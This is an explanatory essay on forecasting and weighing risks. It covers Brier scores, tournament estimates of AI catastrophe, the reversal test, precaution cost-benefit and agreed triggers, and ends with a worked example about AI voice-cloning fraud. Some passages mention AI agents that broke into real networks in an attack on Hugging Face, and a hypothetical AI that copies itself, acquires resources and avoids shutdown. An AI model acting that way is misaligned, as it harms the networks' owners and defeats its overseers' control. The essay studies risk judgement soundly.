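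The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, so asking several people and taking the middle answer is an easy way to improve a forecast. But neither a trend nor a median helps much with a danger that has no history, since everyone in the group may be guessing.

### Arguing the other side

People who look for reasons to believe something usually find them, as the worried father did, and trying to be fair doesn't help very much. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) had people with strong views on capital punishment read studies of whether it deters murder. They told some to be as unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves whether they would have rated each study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction. The second instruction reduced bias more, and a separate experiment on how people judge personalities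 gave a similar result.

The method also helps with *anchoring*, the tendency to make estimates too close to a number one has already seen, even when that number is a poor guide. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts who listed arguments against a suggested figure were less influenced by it. Someone who has just read that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone could therefore list reasons why that might be too high or, if the figure was 0.1%, why it might be too low.

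A few good objections to one's own view are enough. As with the list of heart risks, someone who tries to list ten and can think of only three may take the difficulty as a sign that she was right.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends judging the strength of the evidence that an AI risk will happen separately from the strength of the evidence that it won't. Two people might both put the risk at 50%, one because she has strong evidence on each side and the other because he has none on either. The second person should expect to change his estimate much more when the first good evidence arrives.

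### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, proposed a way to detect status quo bias, the preference for keeping things as they are. Their example was a safe and affordable means of raising human intelligence. Under their test, someone who thinks raising intelligence would be bad overall considers whether lowering it would be good. If she thinks that would be bad too, she needs to explain why the present level happens to be the best of all possible levels, since that would be a remarkable coincidence.

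Suppose a patient objects to his hospital using more AI to read scans. To apply the test, we ask whether he would want the hospital to use less. If he would, the test reveals no inconsistency, and his objection may be a good one. If he wouldn't, he needs a reason to think the present amount is right. He may have one, such as the cost of retraining staff or the need to see how the current system performs before extending it.

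Bostrom and Ord also proposed a second version for people who do offer such reasons. Suppose half the hospital's radiologists retire, and it brings in AI to keep its diagnoses as accurate as before. Two years later it hires replacements, so keeping the AI as well would make diagnoses more accurate than they ever were. If the patient would now keep the AI, it is hard to see why he opposed it at the start, unless he was really concerned about the cost of introducing it.

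The test is an argument, not a proven treatment for bias, and it applies only to things that people can increase or decrease. It gives little reason to attribute the fear of superintelligence to bias. Most people with that fear would welcome slower AI progress, so they pass the test. The effects of a system far beyond human ability would also be hard to predict, and people can reasonably prefer a tolerable present to a gamble even if they don't think the present is ideal.

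### Dated claims and the Brier score

No one can check a general fear about AI until it is made specific. Someone who breaks it into several claims, such as "An AI system will shut down a hospital's computers before the end of 2027," will find out within a few years how accurate her predictions are.

The usual way to score a forecast is the *Brier score*. Count the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtract it from the stated probability, and square the result:

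(p − outcome)².

The Brier score runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. If this is scored as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters got (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and the specialists got 0.84, both close to the worst possible. An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25.

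A single question is a poor test of a forecaster. If she says 2.3% about 50 events and one of them happens, her average Brier score is 0.02, which is excellent.

The score also rewards honesty. If she believes an event is 30% likely and says so, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If she says 10% to sound calm, or 50% to sound concerned, her expected score is 0.25, a worse result.

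Training improves forecasting accuracy a little. In a series of tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies, the political scientist Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training in probability and common biases made forecasts 6 to 11% more accurate. AI may help too. *AI-augmented predictions* reports that people who consulted a language model prompted to reason like a superforecaster were 41% more accurate than people with a weaker model that gave no specific forecasts, when one unusual question was excluded. A deliberately flawed version of the superforecaster assistant still improved accuracy by 29%.

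Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that superforecasters still beat AI systems on a public test of forecasting. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in that result, but it acknowledges that most questions scored so far had short deadlines. Nearly all the evidence on forecasting skill has the same limitation.

### What forecasters expect from AI

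The 2022 tournament lasted from June to October, and its organisers paid participants for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The table gives the median estimates for AI, as Hadshar reports them. A catastrophe here means more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
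| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), four months of argument hardly changed anyone's mind. The paper suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried others were. Some participants instead blamed the format, which required them to argue in written comments and often wait a week for a reply.

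The specialists may not have been typical of their fields. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts in the whole tournament had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out.

In 2023 the institute tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, most of them superforecasters. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the participants spent eight weeks reading, holding calls and debating in writing. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from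 25% to 20%. The debate accounted for little of even this small convergence. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI.

The two sides understood each other's arguments well. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, not far below the worried group's 40%.

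Much of the gap between the sceptics and the worried group came from their starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. The worried group also put more trust in arguments with many steps. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought they had to rely on such arguments, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when people have no choice but to make them.

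The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a larger panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and at 10% if it is rapid. The superforecasters were the most worried about smaller disasters, giving a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. So their low figures for extinction don't come from a general belief that AI is harmless.

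Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve. The tournament's superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred on three written tests and the mathematics competition, and the specialists gave 24.6%. In late 2025 the panel's median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though that meant solving only 5 of 15 problems, so one lucky answer would have noticeably changed the score. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that by December the best model would succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts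 and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that one model had reached 3.1 hours by May.

Underestimating what AI can do is different from underestimating the harm it will do. Forecasters expected AI to help far more novices through the virus laboratory trial than it did. In the 2022 tournament they were also too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they don't underestimate every technology.

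### Why neither group is known to be calibrated on extinction

Nobody can check calibration without many forecasts, and human extinction offers one case at most.

If humanity reached 2100 safely, that would be only weak evidence that the sceptics were right. In the 2023 study, the sceptics gave this outcome a 99.88% chance and the worried group gave it 80%, so it would favour the sceptics by a factor of only 0.9988/0.80, or about 1.25. For the tournament's risk estimates of 0.38% and 3%, the factor is about 1.03.

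Short-term forecasting accuracy is little help in choosing between estimates of long-term risk, because people who predict the next few years well disagree about the next century. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the questions with known answers had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, which weakens any support that the specialists' better forecasts of AI progress might give to their higher risk estimates.

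The organisers also tried to reward accuracy on distant questions by having people predict each other's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of specialists, only five people, put it at 0.24%. But superforecasters did better only at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may already have known. Predicting colleagues' opinions is also a different task from predicting what AI will do.

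A reader with no reason to prefer either group could average their estimates, which gives about a 7% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. She would learn more by keeping both figures and finding out which decisions depend on the difference.

### Which precautions both sides should accept

Under the earlier rule, a precaution is worth taking if p × r × L > C, where r is the share of the harm it prevents. For AI, p could be the superforecasters' 2.13% or the specialists' 12%. L is at least 800 million deaths (10% of humanity), so C must also be measured in lives.

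Monitoring AI agents while companies test them is a cheap precaution, and one that OpenAI had left out before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Suppose monitoring costs $1 billion and removes only a thousandth of the risk. American regulators will typically spend around $10 million to prevent one death, so the cost is equivalent to about 100 lives. On the superforecasters' estimate the monitoring saves 0.0213 × 0.001 × 800 million lives, or about 17,000 on average. On the specialists' it saves 96,000. (A charity that can save lives far more cheaply than regulators do would need a stricter test.)

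Keeping AI progress slow for the rest of the century is a precaution that could lead to many more deaths from disease. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. If that gap lasted for 50 years, about 58 million more people would die with slow progress. The panel put the chance of catastrophe at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid, so r, the proportional reduction in risk, is about 80%, assuming that the pace itself causes the difference.

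| Precaution | Share of risk removed | Cost | Break-even probability | At 2.13% | At 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring agents under test | 0.1% | 100 lives | 0.01% | Worth it | Worth it |
| Slow progress until 2100 | 80% | 58 million lives | 9% | Not worth it | Worth it |
| Banning homework chatbots | None | Lost help with schoolwork | No probability is high enough | Not worth it | Not worth it |

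Two people who agree about p can still disagree about whether to slow AI down, because the 9% break-even point is sensitive to other assumptions. If a typical AI catastrophe would kill half of humanity instead of a tenth, it would fall to 1.8%, and the superforecasters should accept slow progress too. If rapid progress would also cure cancer, C rises and even the specialists might reject slow progress. If only the most careful companies slowed down, r could be close to zero or even negative, because less careful ones would take the lead.

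One sceptic in the 2023 study wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". The same response is right for monitoring but wrong for the slowdown in the table, which would save about 38 million lives on average at 1%, too few to justify it, and 960 million at 25%.

The tournament suggests that the agreement on cheap precautions is real. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, perhaps because they thought too few people were working on AI risk.

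### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

If L is large enough, the rule seems to justify anything. In a 2009 story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks for his victim's wallet and promises to come back the next day with a reward so enormous that even a minute chance of getting it is worth more than the wallet. The same reasoning applies to threats. Suppose extinction would prevent the lives of 10 million billion future people, and somebody claims that banning a harmless food dye has a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction. The ban would then save 10,000 lives on average.

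The simplest reply is that the probabilities for AI aren't tiny. The superforecasters estimated a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, or about 1 in 20,000 a year. An American's chance of dying on the road is about 1 in 8,000 a year, and few people would call wearing a seat belt fanatical.

This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the rule multiplies p by r. The chance of an AI catastrophe may be 2%, but the chance that a given donation prevents it could be one in a billion.

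Many small risks can add up to a large one. For example, a thousand independent risks of 1 in 10,000 give a 9.5% chance that at least one of them happens. Some philosophers would ignore any probability below a certain level, but a person who applied that rule to each risk separately would ignore the total as well.

A better reason to distrust such calculations is that people can't estimate tiny probabilities. In one public survey by the institute, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they answered in odds (such as 1 in 10 million) than in percentages. If the form of the question can change an estimate that much, there is no real support for a decision that depends on the probability being one in a trillion rather than one in a billion billion. The food dye might also increase the risk of extinction with the same tiny probability, and nobody has evidence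 either way.

One practical check is to count only people alive today and see whether a precaution is still worth taking. Monitoring passes easily, but by this count the ban on food dye would save less than a hundredth of a life. People who care about future generations may think this check is too strict, but a precaution that passes doesn't depend on the contested part of the argument.

### Reversible precautions and agreed triggers

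A precaution is easier to justify if people can drop it when the danger turns out to be imaginary. Suppose a permanent restriction on some AI system sacrifices benefits worth 100 and would halve a loss of 1,000 if the danger is real. If the chance of that is 10%, the restriction prevents a loss of 50 on average, so it isn't worth it. A one-year restriction sacrifices 5, and tests during that year show whether the danger is real. If it is, people make the restriction permanent, giving up another 100 to prevent a loss of 500. On average the one-year restriction is worth 0.1 × 400 − 5 = 35.

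The restriction is worthwhile only if the harm could happen, or become impossible to undo, during that year. Otherwise people could run the same tests without restricting anything and end up 5 better off. Publishing a model for anyone to download can't be undone, because nobody can recall the copies. OpenAI could hold back a larger GPT-2 and still release it later.

Restrictions tend to last, as the American restriction on irradiated food did. A restriction should therefore expire on a set date unless someone makes the case for renewing it.

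Triggers commit people to act if something specific happens. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for events before 2030 that would change the minds of AI sceptics and people worried about AI. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR or a similar group that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics said that demonstrations like this would move them more than theory, and the worried group would relax somewhat if years went by without one.

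Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how much such an event might matter with a sceptic who puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 1%. She thinks the event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, her estimate will rise to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 0.41%. Suppose a strict limit on the most capable systems would do more good than harm only if the chance of catastrophe were above 2%. She should oppose the limit today, but she can sign an agreement to impose it if the event happens. A colleague who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% would like the limit now, but may accept the agreement as the best he can get.

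The wording of forecasts and safety agreements needs care. The institute's panel had to predict when a major government would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the American government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. If a safety agreement had used the same criterion, its signatories would have argued over whether the ban met it. The attack on Hugging Face could cause a similar argument, since the agents broke into real networks but did not resist being switched off.

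A written trigger also guards against faulty memory. Researchers tried and failed to restore Americans' earlier view of the terrorism risk, so it would be unwise to rely on people to remember in 2030 what would have alarmed them in 2026.

### One worry from start to finish

The father has now read about criminals who use AI to imitate a relative's voice and ask for money. He lies awake and decides there is a 30% chance it will happen to his family. In the morning he turns this into a claim he can check: "Within twelve months, someone using AI to impersonate one of us will steal at least $1,000."

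For a base rate, he uses the nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025. If households had lost all of it, at $10,000 each, about 1 household in 60 would have been a victim. Much of the money came from businesses or from frauds that involved no impersonation, but many victims never report a loss, so he starts with an estimate of 1%.

Losses have roughly doubled since 2022, when they were $10.3 billion. They will reach about $42 billion in 2031 if they grow by the same amount each year, or about $87 billion if they grow by the same percentage. The panel's median expert expects $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The choice of trend matters much less for next year. Even the rapid forecast for 2026, $31 billion, is only about one and a half times the 2025 figure, so he moves to 1.5%.

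Next he argues the other side. His bank blocks unusual transfers, his daughter never asks for money by phone, and he now expects the trick. But while making this list, he remembers his mother, who lives alone and answers every call. He settles on 2%.

He had also planned to complain about his bank's growing use of AI, so he tries the reversal test and asks himself whether he would want the bank to use less than it does now. He would not, because the bank uses AI to spot fraud. He also has no particular reason to think today's amount is ideal, so he drops the complaint.

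He then considers two precautions, assuming a likely loss of $10,000. The first is a family password, plus a rule that anyone who gets an urgent request hangs up and calls back. He values the time this takes at $20 and thinks it would prevent half of such thefts. At a 2% chance of theft, it saves 0.02 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $100 on average, and it would be worth doing at any probability above 0.4%. The second is to close his mother's online account. That might prevent 80% of the harm, but the trips to the bank would cost her about $600 a year in time and fares, so closing it is worthwhile only above 7.5%. At 2% it's a mistake, although he would have done it if he had acted on the 30% he believed in the middle of the night.

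Instead he asks his mother whether she would accept a lower transfer limit, which she can raise again whenever she likes. They agree to set it if anyone tries the trick on the family, or if the FBI reports losses above $31 billion for 2026.

He writes the 2% on the calendar for next year. His Brier score will be 0.0004 if nothing happens and 0.96 if the thieves succeed, but he can't learn much about his judgement from one result. So he adds some predictions with less certain outcomes, starting with a 30% chance that the FBI's figure will be above $31 billion.
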